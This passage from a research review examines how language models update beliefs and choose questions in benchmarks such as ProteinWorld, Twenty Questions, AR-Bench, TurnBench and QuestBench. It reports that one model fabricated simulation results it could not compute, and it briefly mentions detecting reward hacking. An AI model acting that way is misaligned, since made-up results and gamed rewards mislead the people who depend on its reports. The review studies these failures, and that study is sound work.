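This result supports the probabilities in ProteinWorld, where the model writes the whole vector in one reply. It gives weaker support to the scores in Twenty Questions, where each prompt asks about one animal. Scaling the scores can't fix a list in which "snowy owl" scores higher than "owl".

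Coherence is also separate from whether a model acts on its stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests the link between stated beliefs and actions directly, and notes that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the laws of probability. A questioner could also write a coherent vector and then ignore it when choosing a question.

### Comparing a belief with the exact posterior

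The second test by Filbry and colleagues checks whether a model's belief moves by the right amount by comparing it with the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the same evidence. In Twenty Questions, the probability of each answer for each animal isn't known for certain, so the team asks the model for these probabilities and multiplies them together. The test therefore checks only whether the model is self-consistent. A model that assigns a high probability to penguins being able to fly could pass, and so could one that gives every answer a 50% chance for every animal, because both its belief and the calculated posterior would stay uniform.

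ProteinWorld provides a posterior, computed independently of the model, as a standard for checking the model's beliefs. Each of its five worlds contains eight protein classes with invented names, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Every class has eight numerical attributes, and the model receives their exact distributions. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute, and the posterior follows from a standard formula. In the hard version, attributes influence one another and experiments combine several of them, usually with noise. No formula gives the posterior in this version, so the team estimates it by simulation.

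The team published a small example of the simple version with four proteins. One experiment returned a value of −1.47, which was about 29 times as likely for the protein Xylocorein as for Nebulase and practically impossible for the other two. From equal starting probabilities, the exact posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. When Gemma-4-31B answered directly, it gave 0.643 and 0.357, which is the right order but puts Nebulase at more than ten times its exact probability. With reasoning switched on, it gave 0.967 and 0.033.

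To measure the error across many games, the team uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, this time from the exact posterior to the model's belief:

divergence = Σ exact × log(exact / model)

A perfect match scores zero. Computed in this direction, the formula penalises a model heavily for dismissing a candidate that is still possible. To avoid dividing by zero, the team raises any zero probability to one in a million.

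The table gives Gemini-2.5-Pro's beliefs after two experiments in an example of the hard version, along with divergences calculated from those beliefs.

| Belief | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated posterior | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
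| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | About 0 |

In the "reasoning only" run, the model recognised that the problem needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, so it described the procedure and made up the results. When the prompt forbade simulation, it replaced distributions with their averages and concluded that two of the proteins were impossible. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. Gemma-4-31B, also without code, recognised that it couldn't run a simulation and went straight to an approximation, so not all reasoning models fabricate results in this situation.

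The ranking of the two failures depends on the measure. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.59 for the made-up simulation and 0.42 for the run that ruled out two proteins. By that measure, the second belief is better, and it also ranks the right protein first. The divergence reverses the order because it heavily penalizes the two zeros. That penalty is reasonable for a questioner that has to keep updating, since later evidence can't raise a candidate's probability from zero.

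### What a bad belief costs

A poor belief matters most if it leads to worse questions and a wrong answer. In their third test, Filbry and colleagues therefore compare the model with an ideal player that applies Bayes' rule exactly and uses its own belief to choose experiments. They measure the model's shortfall as the difference between the probabilities that the ideal player and the model assign to the true target.

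The evaluation used 40 games of Twenty Questions, each with a different animal, and 40 runs of ProteinWorld with up to six experiments each. None of the five models tested without reasoning (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B) stayed close to the exact posterior in either task. All five ended at least 30 percentage points behind the ideal player, and the weaker ones finished Twenty Questions with almost no success.

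The three newer models can also reason before answering, which reduced the errors and their effects in both tasks. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers in Twenty Questions. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the reasoning models had divergences close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal player throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes, or answers cut short when the model reached its limit on reasoning length. After reaching the correct posterior, the models often wasted thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rechecking it.

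In the hard version, the team measured performance only for Gemini-2.5-Pro. With reasoning alone, the model's beliefs were far from the simulated posterior, and it did much worse than the ideal player. Code execution brought both gaps close to zero.

The ProteinWorld comparison is more convincing because the models wrote out their probabilities both with and without reasoning. In Twenty Questions, the team used the probabilities that models without reasoning assigned to the words "Yes" and "No", but used written numbers for models with reasoning. Part of the improvement there may come from this change of method. If a model answering directly puts nearly all its probability on one word, its belief will look overconfident even if it could have written a moderate number.

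The apparent loss of consistency after ten answers may partly reflect which games were still going. The team stopped recording divergence once the questioner had found the animal, so the averages for later turns cover only unfinished games, which probably had harder animals. The ideal player also follows a more lenient rule, removing an animal only if a single answer has a chance of 0.2 or less for that animal, whereas the model loses any animal whose overall score falls below 0.2.

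### Following the probability of the true target

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the log-probability that the questioning model assigns to the target, which the researchers know, after each turn of Twenty Questions. This requires neither a list of candidates nor an exact posterior. The log-probability should rise over the game if the model is learning from the answers.

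*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* gives a formula for the change on each turn, where b is the probability of the true target:

change = log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.08, it quadruples, which is a gain of 2 bits. If it then falls to 0.04 and rises to 0.16, the changes are −1 and +2 bits. The total is 3 bits, the same as for a direct rise from 0.02 to 0.16, so the sum depends only on the first and last values. The individual changes show on which turns the model's belief improved or got worse.

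By this measure, Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) enabled the models to make coherent updates that they had not made before. The researchers also found that the measure could detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended.

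This agrees with the finding by Filbry and colleagues that models often handle evidence badly, but the two methods would catch different mistakes. A model that jumps to 0.9 on the right animal after one vague answer scores very well if only the target's probability counts, but comparing it with the exact posterior would show that the jump is unjustified. A fall in the target's probability can also be correct. In the four-candidate example, if D is the target, a "yes" should lower its probability from 0.25 to 0.208.

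### Updates that are too small or too large

Samanta and colleagues give models the evidence directly, so the quality of a model's questions can't affect the result. They tested seven models without a separate reasoning mode, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The simplest task is a coin with an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

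(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After eight heads in ten flips, the correct probability is 9/12, or 0.75. The small models often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger ones separated the coins better but often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the correct value was much more moderate.

The prompt may account for some of this overshoot. It asks the model to predict the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model that has estimated the bias correctly could still put nearly all its probability on "heads". Also asking the model to write the chance of heads as a percentage would show how much of the overshoot comes from a wrong estimate of the bias.

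In an earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues concluded that models broadly follow Bayes' rule on coin flips and go wrong mainly because they start from poor assumptions about the coin. Samanta and colleagues accept that models can do this, but think the ability depends heavily on circumstances. In their tests, small models could behave visibly differently when the same flips arrived one per turn instead of all in one prompt. The difference was smaller in larger models.

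In a second task, the model sees 50 film ratings from a simulated user who belongs to one of four types, and must identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Neutral labels replace titles and genres, so the model can use only the pattern of ratings. The table gives the total variation distance from the exact answer on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Model | Error in the user's type | Error in the predicted rating |
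|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type but worse at giving the right probabilities for the rating. Some error is unavoidable, because the exact calculation uses the full distribution of ratings for each type and the models are given only averages. That doesn't explain why the error grows with size. Larger models may put too much probability on a single star rating, while smaller ones spread it out and come closer to the exact distribution without inferring any more about the user. Telling a model which type it had picked as most likely modestly and unevenly improved some models' predictions.

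A similar pattern appeared when the models judged the urgency of medical symptoms. The strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, such as exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but often failed to correct their judgement for it. Even when patients reported accurately, the seven models raised between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases to "emergency".

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also examines the effect of model size, using a score for how coherent a model's belief updates are. Samanta and colleagues cite it as evidence that updates are only partly coherent and improve with scale. Their own results show improvement with scale for the user's type, but not for the coin or the predicted rating, so a bigger model can track the hidden target better without being better calibrated.

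Overreaction can also occur in models that reason. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests for it without an exact posterior. The test relies on the fact that a rational belief must equal the average of the possible beliefs after the next answer, weighted by their chances. In the four-candidate example, "yes" has a chance of 0.6 and raises the belief in A to 0.375, while "no" has a chance of 0.4 and lowers it to 0.0625. The weighted average is 0.25, the same as the starting belief. If a model's high beliefs regularly fall on the next turn, its earlier updates must have been too large.

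The September 2026 study found this kind of overreaction in reasoning models that were choosing biochemical experiments. The first results overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs, while later updates were better calibrated. Results in ProteinWorld were near-perfect, but that task gives the model its starting probabilities and every distribution it needs, so only a calculation remains. In an ordinary search for good experiments, the model has to judge how much weight to give its prior knowledge relative to the new data.

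### When Bayes' rule gives worse answers

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (May 2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured how far an update departs from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the study compared updates with the product of the model's own starting probabilities and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the task itself.

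Bayes' rule can't correct errors in the probabilities it is given. Suppose the answerer says that the target has feathers and then that it has a beak, and the model estimates that each answer is nine times as likely for an eagle as for a bat. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the eagle are 81 to 1 if the two answers are independent. But an answerer that has the wrong animal in mind will probably be wrong about both, so the second answer adds almost nothing and the odds should stay near 9 to 1. A model that roughly allows for this dependence will be more accurate than one that multiplies the two ratios exactly.

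This appears to conflict with the results of Filbry and colleagues, whose models performed much worse when they departed from Bayes' rule. The difference probably lies in where the likelihoods come from. In ProteinWorld, the likelihoods are the ones that generated the data, so no other method can beat exact updating on average. In their Twenty Questions, the team elicits the likelihoods with almost the same prompt that produces the answers, so the two should fit unusually well. The model's own likelihoods have no such match with answers from a human player or a real patient. An exact calculation from them may then assign high probability to a wrong candidate, and a small gap from Bayes' rule is weaker evidence that the belief is accurate.

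## What models do with the answers they get

In AR-Bench's number game, it is easy to see when a model fails to use an informative answer, because each code is either consistent with the reply or ruled out by it.

### How much a reply rules out

If a guess of 1958 has three digits in place and none misplaced, 24 of the 5,040 possible codes remain, as in the earlier example with 1957.

If the questioner opens with 1234 and learns that none of the digits are in the code, the code must use four of the other six digits, which leaves 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 possibilities. That is only one in 14 of the original codes, so the reply provides 3.8 bits of information, a full bit more than the average first guess, even though it may look like a failure.

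A poor second guess can still waste a turn. After that reply, guessing 4321 gains no information, because the questioner already knows that all four digits are wrong. Guessing 5678 gains about 2.8 bits on average, and each of its 11 possible replies leaves at most 88 codes.

The 24 codes left after 1958 allow a similar comparison:

| Next guess | How its replies divide the 24 codes | Expected gain in bits |
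|---|---|---|
| 1958 again | 24 | 0 |
| 1952 | 15, 5, 3, 1 | 1.46 |
| 1293 | 9, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.45 |

Like 1923 in the earlier example, 1293 can't be the code but is the best guess of the three. It keeps the 1, moves the 9 and tries two new digits, so the reply gives information about several positions at once. Guessing 1952 mainly tests whether the 8 was wrong, and the most likely reply leaves 15 codes.

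### Two games by the same model

Zhou and colleagues published two complete number games played by GPT-4o, one solved and one failed. The table shows the first six guesses in each. A reply of "1 + 2" means that one digit is in the right place and two others are in the code but in the wrong place. "Codes left" is the number of codes that fit every reply so far.

| Guess | Solved game | Reply | Codes left | Failed game | Reply | Codes left |
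|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1234 | 0 + 0 | 360 | 1234 | 1 + 0 | 480 |
| 2 | 5678 | 0 + 2 | 84 | 1567 | 1 + 1 | 90 |
| 3 | 9067 | 0 + 3 | 24 | 1589 | 1 + 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 7089 | 1 + 3 | 2 | 1890 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8907 | 2 + 2 | 1 | 1985 | 1 + 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 8709 | 4 + 0 | 1 | 1789 | 1 + 1 | 1 |

In both games, five replies were enough to identify the code. GPT-4o's fifth guess in the failed game, 1985, was excellent because each of the three remaining codes (1058, 1905 and 1978) would have produced a different reply. The reply left only 1058, but GPT-4o didn't guess it in any of the next 20 rounds. The replies to those 20 guesses could be worked out from the first five, so they couldn't add any information.

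GPT-4o also failed to use the later replies. Its eighth guess, 1958, had three digits in place. It then tried 1952, and the number in place fell to two, which proves that the 8 was right. GPT-4o still spent the next seven guesses trying other digits there. One of these was 1950, which had two digits in place and one misplaced, so the code contains a 0 somewhere other than the end. Even without the first seven replies, only three codes were possible at that point: 0958, 1058 and 1908. GPT-4o never tried the 0 in any other position. Its final answer was 1958, which it had already guessed eight times, and each reply had shown that one digit was wrong.

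If GPT-4o had guessed 1293 after 1958, the reply would have been one digit in place and none misplaced. The replies to those two guesses alone leave four possible codes: 1058, 1458, 1658 and 1758. Guessing 2034 next would have identified 1058, the only one of the four with a digit in the same place as in 2034, so the model could have named the code on its eleventh guess.

### Results from AR-Bench

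The scores show that failures like this one were normal for the models of 2024 and early 2025. Each model played 100 number games, with up to 25 guesses per game. Computer searches have found strategies that always solve this game, also known as Bulls and Cows, within seven guesses.

| Model | Number games solved | Detective cases solved | Overlap score in situation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 54% | 63 |
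| Llama-3.1-405B | 12% | 43% | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 40% | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 62% | 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4% | 12% | 51 |
| QwQ-32B | 1% | 57% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 31% | 43 |

QwQ-32B was an early open-weight reasoning model, so training a model to reason at length did not by itself solve the number game. More guesses helped only a little: with 100 rounds, Llama-3.1-70B solved 18% of the games instead of 8%.

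GPT-4o's last guesses averaged 70.1% on the closeness score described earlier. If the 35 solved games each ended on the correct code, the other 65 averaged about 54%, equivalent to roughly two digits in place. The failed game above ended with three digits in place, which would be closer than average for a failed game.

Zhou and colleagues also sorted two models' failures by type of error. The percentages are shares of each model's failed games, and one game can show both types.

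| Task | Type of error | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | Misread the feedback | 78% | 61% |
| Number game | Found a correct digit but not its position | 81% | 55% |
| Detective cases | Asked about the wrong period of time | 10% | 31% |
| Detective cases | Overlooked key evidence | 61% | 15% |
| Situation puzzles | Overlooked key evidence | 36% | 44% |
| Situation puzzles | Added unsupported details to the solution | 90% | 72% |

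GPT-4o's two percentages for the number game add up to 116%, so at least 16% of its failures involved both errors. In the failed game above, for example, GPT-4o kept replacing the 8 after a reply had proved that digit correct, and it found the 0 but not its position.

In the detective cases, GPT-4o's two percentages add up to 46%, so more than half of its failures fit neither type. The table covers a much larger share of the failures in the number game than in the interrogations. It also mixes poor questions, such as asking a suspect about the wrong part of the day, with poor uses of an answer, such as misreading a digit count.

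Undergraduates solved 100% of the number games they played and 80% of the detective cases, and scored 67 on the situation puzzles. Zhou and colleagues call this a "demo-level" test, because a large one would have cost too much, and it is too small to establish that people never fail at the number game. The gap between people and GPT-4o was widest in the number game, at 65 percentage points, compared with 26 in the detective cases and 4 in the situation puzzles. The number game requires no knowledge of the world, so a lack of such knowledge can't explain GPT-4o's failures there.

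### Newer models on similar tasks

The closest comparison for the reasoning models of 2025 is TurnBench, in which a questioner also has to deduce a code from a program's replies. Zhang and colleagues ran its normal mode both with the model writing only its moves and with the model also writing out its reasoning before each move.

| Model | Games won, moves only | Games won, with written reasoning |
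|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 57.8% | 81.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 7.0% | 32.6% |

GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason privately before it replies, improved the most. It could use the same verifiers in both versions, so the information it needed was always available. Even the three models that reason privately gained 12 to 24 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning acts as a memory for later steps. This fits the failed number game, where GPT-4o had a list of its guesses and replies but no record of what they implied. But the comparison can't isolate this effect, because a model that reasons in writing may also choose better tests.

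On the hardest third of the normal games, the best score was 61.1%. In Nightmare mode, DeepSeek-R1 won only 6.7% of games, a lower rate than either of the two models reported earlier. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, July 2026) found that leading reasoning models fell short on a broader set of 40 interactive tasks.

The clinical task in MT-InfoSeek shows what models from 2025 and 2026 do after asking for all the information they need. The next table covers cases in which three findings were missing and the model asked about all three in the order the clinical guideline follows. Huang and colleagues ran the task once without reference material and once with the text of all 59 decision trees behind the cases.

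| Model | Correct without the decision trees | Correct with the decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% of 61 cases | 97.9% of 243 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 69.6% of 23 | 94.0% of 184 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.6% of 22 | 94.4% of 195 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 39.1% of 23 | 74.8% of 155 |

Without the trees, every model sometimes gave the wrong recommendation after asking all the right questions. Three of the four were nearly always right once they had the trees, so most of their earlier mistakes probably came from not knowing what the findings meant for treatment rather than from losing track of the answers. The fourth, gpt-oss-20B, still got a quarter of its cases wrong when it had both the findings and the rule for interpreting them.

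Accuracy also varied with the order of the questions. Without the trees, GPT-5-mini was right in 61.7% of the 60 cases in which it asked about the same three findings in the wrong order, about 20 points lower than when it asked in the right order. Huang and colleagues conclude that a wrong order lowers accuracy, but a model that doesn't know the guideline will tend both to ask in the wrong order and to misjudge the result. With the trees, GPT-5-mini was right in 93.3% of the cases in which it asked in the wrong order, which suggests that missing knowledge explains much of the difference, though there were only 15 such cases.

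### Separating the questions from the conclusion

Researchers can use transcript transfer to tell whether a model asks poor questions or misreads good answers. They give several models the same finished set of questions and answers and ask each one to name the target. Differences in their scores must then come from how they draw conclusions.

Huang and colleagues tested how well models could identify the target from the dialogues of their Twenty Questions games. Stronger models did so more reliably from the same dialogue, so some of the original failures came from not combining the answers correctly. This helps explain why GPT-5 won more games as the questioner than GPT-5-mini did when GPT-5-mini answered for both, although their questions were almost equally informative by the team's measure.

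A Twenty Questions dialogue often doesn't contain enough information to identify the object. If the answers fit three objects equally well, a model guessing from the answers alone will be right only a third of the time, even if it interprets them perfectly. A model can do better by guessing which objects people tend to choose for such games, but this has little to do with reading the answers. Comparing models only on dialogues that leave one plausible object would remove this advantage.

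Zhou and colleagues gave five models the same transcripts from AR-Bench, some by Llama-3.1-70B and some by Llama-3.1-405B, and had each model write the conclusion. In each cell of the table, the first score is for the 70B model's transcripts and the second is for the 405B model's.

| Model that concludes | Number game | Detective cases | Situation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 / 11 | 41 / 47 | 34 / 29 |
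| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 / 11 | 42 / 44 | 48 / 42 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7 / 11 | 52 / 46 | 48 / 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 10 | 53 / 51 | 37 / 39 |
| GPT-4o | 8 / 13 | 46 / 52 | 50 / 48 |

In the number game, it made almost no difference which model read the transcripts. GPT-4o solved 8% and 13% of the games from these transcripts, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 7% and 11%. When they chose their own guesses, GPT-4o solved 35% and Llama-3.1-8B solved none. GPT-4o's lower scores on the transcripts therefore don't show that its advantage lay entirely in asking. The most likely explanation is that the original player had already guessed the code in the solved games, so the model reading the transcript only had to copy the guess with four digits in place. In the other games, either the replies didn't identify the code or no model could work it out.

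These scores don't show whether a model failed because it gathered too little information or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the answers. A short program could determine this by checking all 5,040 possible codes against each transcript and counting how many fit. If only one fits, the transcript has final sufficiency, meaning it contains enough information to identify the code, and the error is in the model's conclusion. This was the case in GPT-4o's failed game, where the only code that fits is 1058.

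The readers' scores differed much more on the situation puzzles. Given the same transcripts, the best reader scored 16 points higher than the worst in one set and 21 points higher in the other. Some of this gap may reflect writing style, which affects the overlap score. In the detective cases, the ranking changed with the transcripts. Llama-3.1-405B scored six points higher on the 70B model's transcripts than on its own, while GPT-4o did the reverse, so differences of that size are a weak indication of which model reads evidence better.

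In Badola and colleagues' film task, one Gemini model asked the ten questions and another chose a film for the simulated viewer from a new list. The team tested a stronger model handing over to a weaker one, and the reverse. The score depends on how highly the viewer ranks the chosen film. The team published the scores of these two mixed pairs, and reported that the stronger model lost 11% when the weaker one chose the film, while the weaker model gained 13% when the stronger one chose. The other two scores in the table follow from those percentages, and are ranges because the percentages could be relative changes or percentage points.

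| Who asks the questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses | Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 84–86% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.7% | about 63–67% |

In the full table, replacing Flash with Pro as the questioner raises the score about as much as replacing it as the chooser, so asking questions and choosing the answer seem to have mattered about equally in this task. Badola and colleagues put more emphasis on the final step, because a capable model could make up for much of the damage from weaker questions.

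This result covers one pair of models and one task, and the hand-over may not separate the two skills completely. In the sample dialogues, the questioners comment on what they think they have learned about the viewer. If the second model saw those comments, it received some of the first model's conclusions along with the answers. Passing on only the questions and replies would separate the skills better.

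The balance could also differ elsewhere. In the 2023 swaps between GPT-4 and Vicuna 7B, for example, which model finished mattered much less when the questions were poor. Transcript transfer also tests only the final reading, when a model can consider all the answers together. In a live game, a misread answer affects the next question too.

### Learning from an unclear answer

A "pass" in Twenty Questions can narrow the search as much as a clear answer. Suppose six candidates remain and the question is whether the object is made of metal. The answer is yes for a key and a spoon, no for a pillow and a candle, and "pass" for an umbrella and a pair of scissors with plastic handles, both partly metal. A pass therefore cuts the six candidates to two, as a yes or a no would, but a questioner that ignores it still has all six.

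The model should also take the pass into account when choosing its next question. Asking whether the object is made of plastic would probably get another pass, because both remaining objects are made of more than one material. Asking whether it is used for cutting would show which of the two it is.

Huang and colleagues found that several of the stronger models won comparatively often even though many of their questions had no clear yes-or-no answer for the likely candidates. They conclude that these models draw partial evidence from a pass and use it to choose later questions.

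This is plausible but indirect, because a strong model could also win by making better use of its clear answers. Researchers could test it with transcript transfer, by deleting the passes from finished dialogues and checking whether the strong readers' accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the passes weren't helping them.

Weaker models can also lose track of clear answers. In one game that Huang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had good evidence from the replies that the target was a bear-like animal, but it returned to candidates that this evidence had ruled out and gave a wrong final answer.

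### Holding on to an early conclusion

A model can also draw a much stronger conclusion from a clear answer than the answer supports. In the film task, each viewer scores a film by multiplying its attributes, such as pace or intellectual depth, by fixed weights and adding up the results. Suppose film A has 3 points more depth than film B and 2 points less pace, and the two are otherwise equal. If the viewer prefers A, the model can safely conclude only that 3 times the weight on depth exceeds 2 times the weight on pace. A viewer with weights of 0.8 for depth and 0.9 for pace would choose A, since 2.4 is more than 1.8, even though pace matters more to them.

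In the sample dialogue that Badola and colleagues published, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite inferred from one comparison between two films that the viewer liked four attributes and wanted less of four others. It then treated the second answer as confirmation that the viewer disliked a focus on dialogue, although the film the viewer preferred had much more of it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made more cautious guesses in its own conversation. When an answer didn't fit its guess about pace and emotional intensity, it reconsidered that guess and asked a question to distinguish between the possible explanations. It still concluded that the viewer probably disliked a strong focus on dialogue, which can't be true because the benchmark gives every attribute a weight between 0 and 1, never a negative one. The mistake may do little harm, because each film has a limited total of points, so one with a lot of dialogue tends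 to have less of what the viewer values more.

TurnBench tests on a larger scale whether models correct early mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recorded each model's first wrong conclusion about a verifier and tracked whether it persisted. By their count, 53.0% of o4-mini-high's first errors persisted, compared with 91.7% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's and 93.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. Gemini-2.5-Flash won 95.3% of its games when it made no such error or corrected it, but only 12.7% when an error persisted.

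These rates probably overstate how often the models persisted in their errors. After 71.9% of its first errors, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote no later conclusion about the same verifier, so it may have kept the error or corrected it without writing the correction down. Hard games may also produce both more lasting errors and more losses, which would make errors appear to affect the outcome more than they do.

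When a model did return to the same verifier, its next conclusion was wrong again about 65% to 70% of the time across the models. If a model was still wrong after four more rounds, its next conclusion was almost certain to be wrong too, although only the most difficult cases were left by then.

A model's overall strength doesn't fully predict how often its errors persist, either. Llama-4-Maverick won about half as many games as DeepSeek-R1, yet only 63.4% of its first errors persisted. The difference between the two Gemini models in the film task may therefore not hold for weak and strong models in general.

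## Judging when enough has been asked

A questioner that interprets every answer correctly can still fail by stopping at the wrong time. To tell whether it stopped too soon or too late, a scorer needs to establish when the answers were enough to identify the target. Huang and colleagues work out this point for MT-InfoSeek from a formal description of each problem.

### The smallest set of facts that settles the answer

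Each problem has variables, constraints that link them, some opening facts, and one target variable. The target's value is known when it is the same in every combination of values that fits the constraints and the facts so far.

Suppose the rules are that Alice is jittery if she is smart, pleasant if she is both jittery and worried, and worried if she is pleasant. Alice is smart, and the questioner must find out whether she is pleasant. She must be jittery, but she may or may not be worried. If she is worried, the second rule means she is pleasant, and if she isn't, the third rule means she can't be. The questioner therefore only needs to ask whether she is worried.

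A set of unknown facts is sufficient if learning all of them would determine the target, whatever their values are. It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller set is sufficient, and its size is called k. In the example, k is 1. Final sufficiency measures whether the target is known once the questioner stops asking. It gives no partial credit, so a model that collects two of three necessary facts scores the same as one that collects none.

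Because k covers the worst case, a particular target may need fewer facts. In the earlier example of the shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle, k is 3 (gills, eggs and feathers), but a "yes" to gills is enough to identify the shark. Huang and colleagues say that the penguin needs all three, which is true if the questioner asks about them in that order. But their formal definition uses the smallest number of facts that identifies the target, and a "yes" to feathers is enough to identify the penguin. By that definition, the turtle is the animal that can need all three. Some sharks lay eggs and none have feathers, so only the question about gills rules out the shark.

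The value of k is also based on the assumption that the questioner chooses all its questions in advance. Suppose a train fare depends on the passenger's age at weekends, and on the hour and the type of seat on weekdays. Someone who must ask for everything at once needs four facts: the day, the age, the hour and the seat. Someone who asks about the day first needs at most two more. One of Huang and colleagues' published logical examples has this structure. Its k is 4, but three well-chosen questions are always enough.

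### QuestBench and the single missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests the case where k is 1. The model reads a problem with one fact missing and picks a question from a list. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many she has now. The model should ask how many she had at first. Asking how many she ate is wrong because the problem already gives that number, and a third option, that no question is necessary, is also wrong.

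The benchmark covers school maths, logic puzzles about Alice, and planning problems in which a robot must rearrange blocks but can't see the whole starting arrangement. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best models picked the right question in over 80% of the maths problems but in only 40–50% of the logic and planning problems. They often failed to pick the right question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts. In the planning problems, they seldom chose the "not sure" option.

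A similar test from August 2026 shows some progress on logic. Huang and colleagues told models that exactly one fact was missing and asked them to name it. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 78.0% of the problems and GPT-5 on 58.5%. The comparison is rough because the problems are not identical to those in QuestBench.

Li and colleagues argue that accuracy on problems with one missing fact (k = 1) is an upper limit on accuracy for harder problems, because after k − 1 good questions any problem has only one missing fact. This makes sense if the model can't ask any extra questions. When it can, it may do much better. GPT-5 collected enough facts in 95.5% of the logic games with three missing facts, although it had named a single missing fact correctly in only 58.5% of problems. It averaged 4.7 questions per game, so it could make up for a bad choice by asking again.

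### Noticing a gap without knowing its size

Before any dialogue, Huang and colleagues had 17 versions of OpenAI and Qwen models estimate k, the number of missing facts, for each logic problem. The options were 0 to 4 and "not sure". The models almost always detected that something was missing, choosing 0 for only 0.6% of the problems on average, but they were much worse at estimating how many facts were missing. GPT-5 was right 93.5% of the time when one fact was missing, 50.0% when two were, and 25.5% when three were.

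Most of the errors were underestimates. The problems with two missing facts are the fairest test, because two of the options are too low and two are too high. On those problems, models underestimated k more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

Some of these underestimates may occur because models count the questions needed in the best case. For example, if Alice is kind exactly when she is generous or patient, k is 2, but a "yes" to either question is enough to show that she is kind, so a model counting this way would answer 1. Asking models to list the facts they counted would show how often this happens.

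Telling the models the true number of missing facts, k, helped only a little when they had to name the whole set. With two missing facts, Gemini-3-Flash's exact matches rose from 22.0% to 34.5%, and GPT-5-mini's from 11.0% to 14.5%. With three, GPT-5's fell from 17.5% to 16.5%. Knowing k helped most when only one fact was missing, where GPT-5 went from 31.0% to 58.5%. Without k, GPT-5's selection included the right fact 64.5% of the time, so it often missed an exact match because it added unnecessary facts.

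The models' written reasoning also suggests that a general sense of missing information helps little. Huang and colleagues searched the reasoning before the first question for general statements that more information was necessary and for plans to ask about particular facts. Models whose plans concentrated on facts from the minimal set were more likely to collect enough information by the end, while the general statements made almost no difference.

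Models sometimes answer a question even after noticing that it lacks necessary information. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems from QuestBench and on a wider collection of unanswerable questions. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, yet they often still gave an answer. All of them abstained less reliably than people did. The human comparison was small, with 83 participants and 24 questions. Participants also chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", which is easier than deciding unprompted not to answer.

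### Why final accuracy misleads

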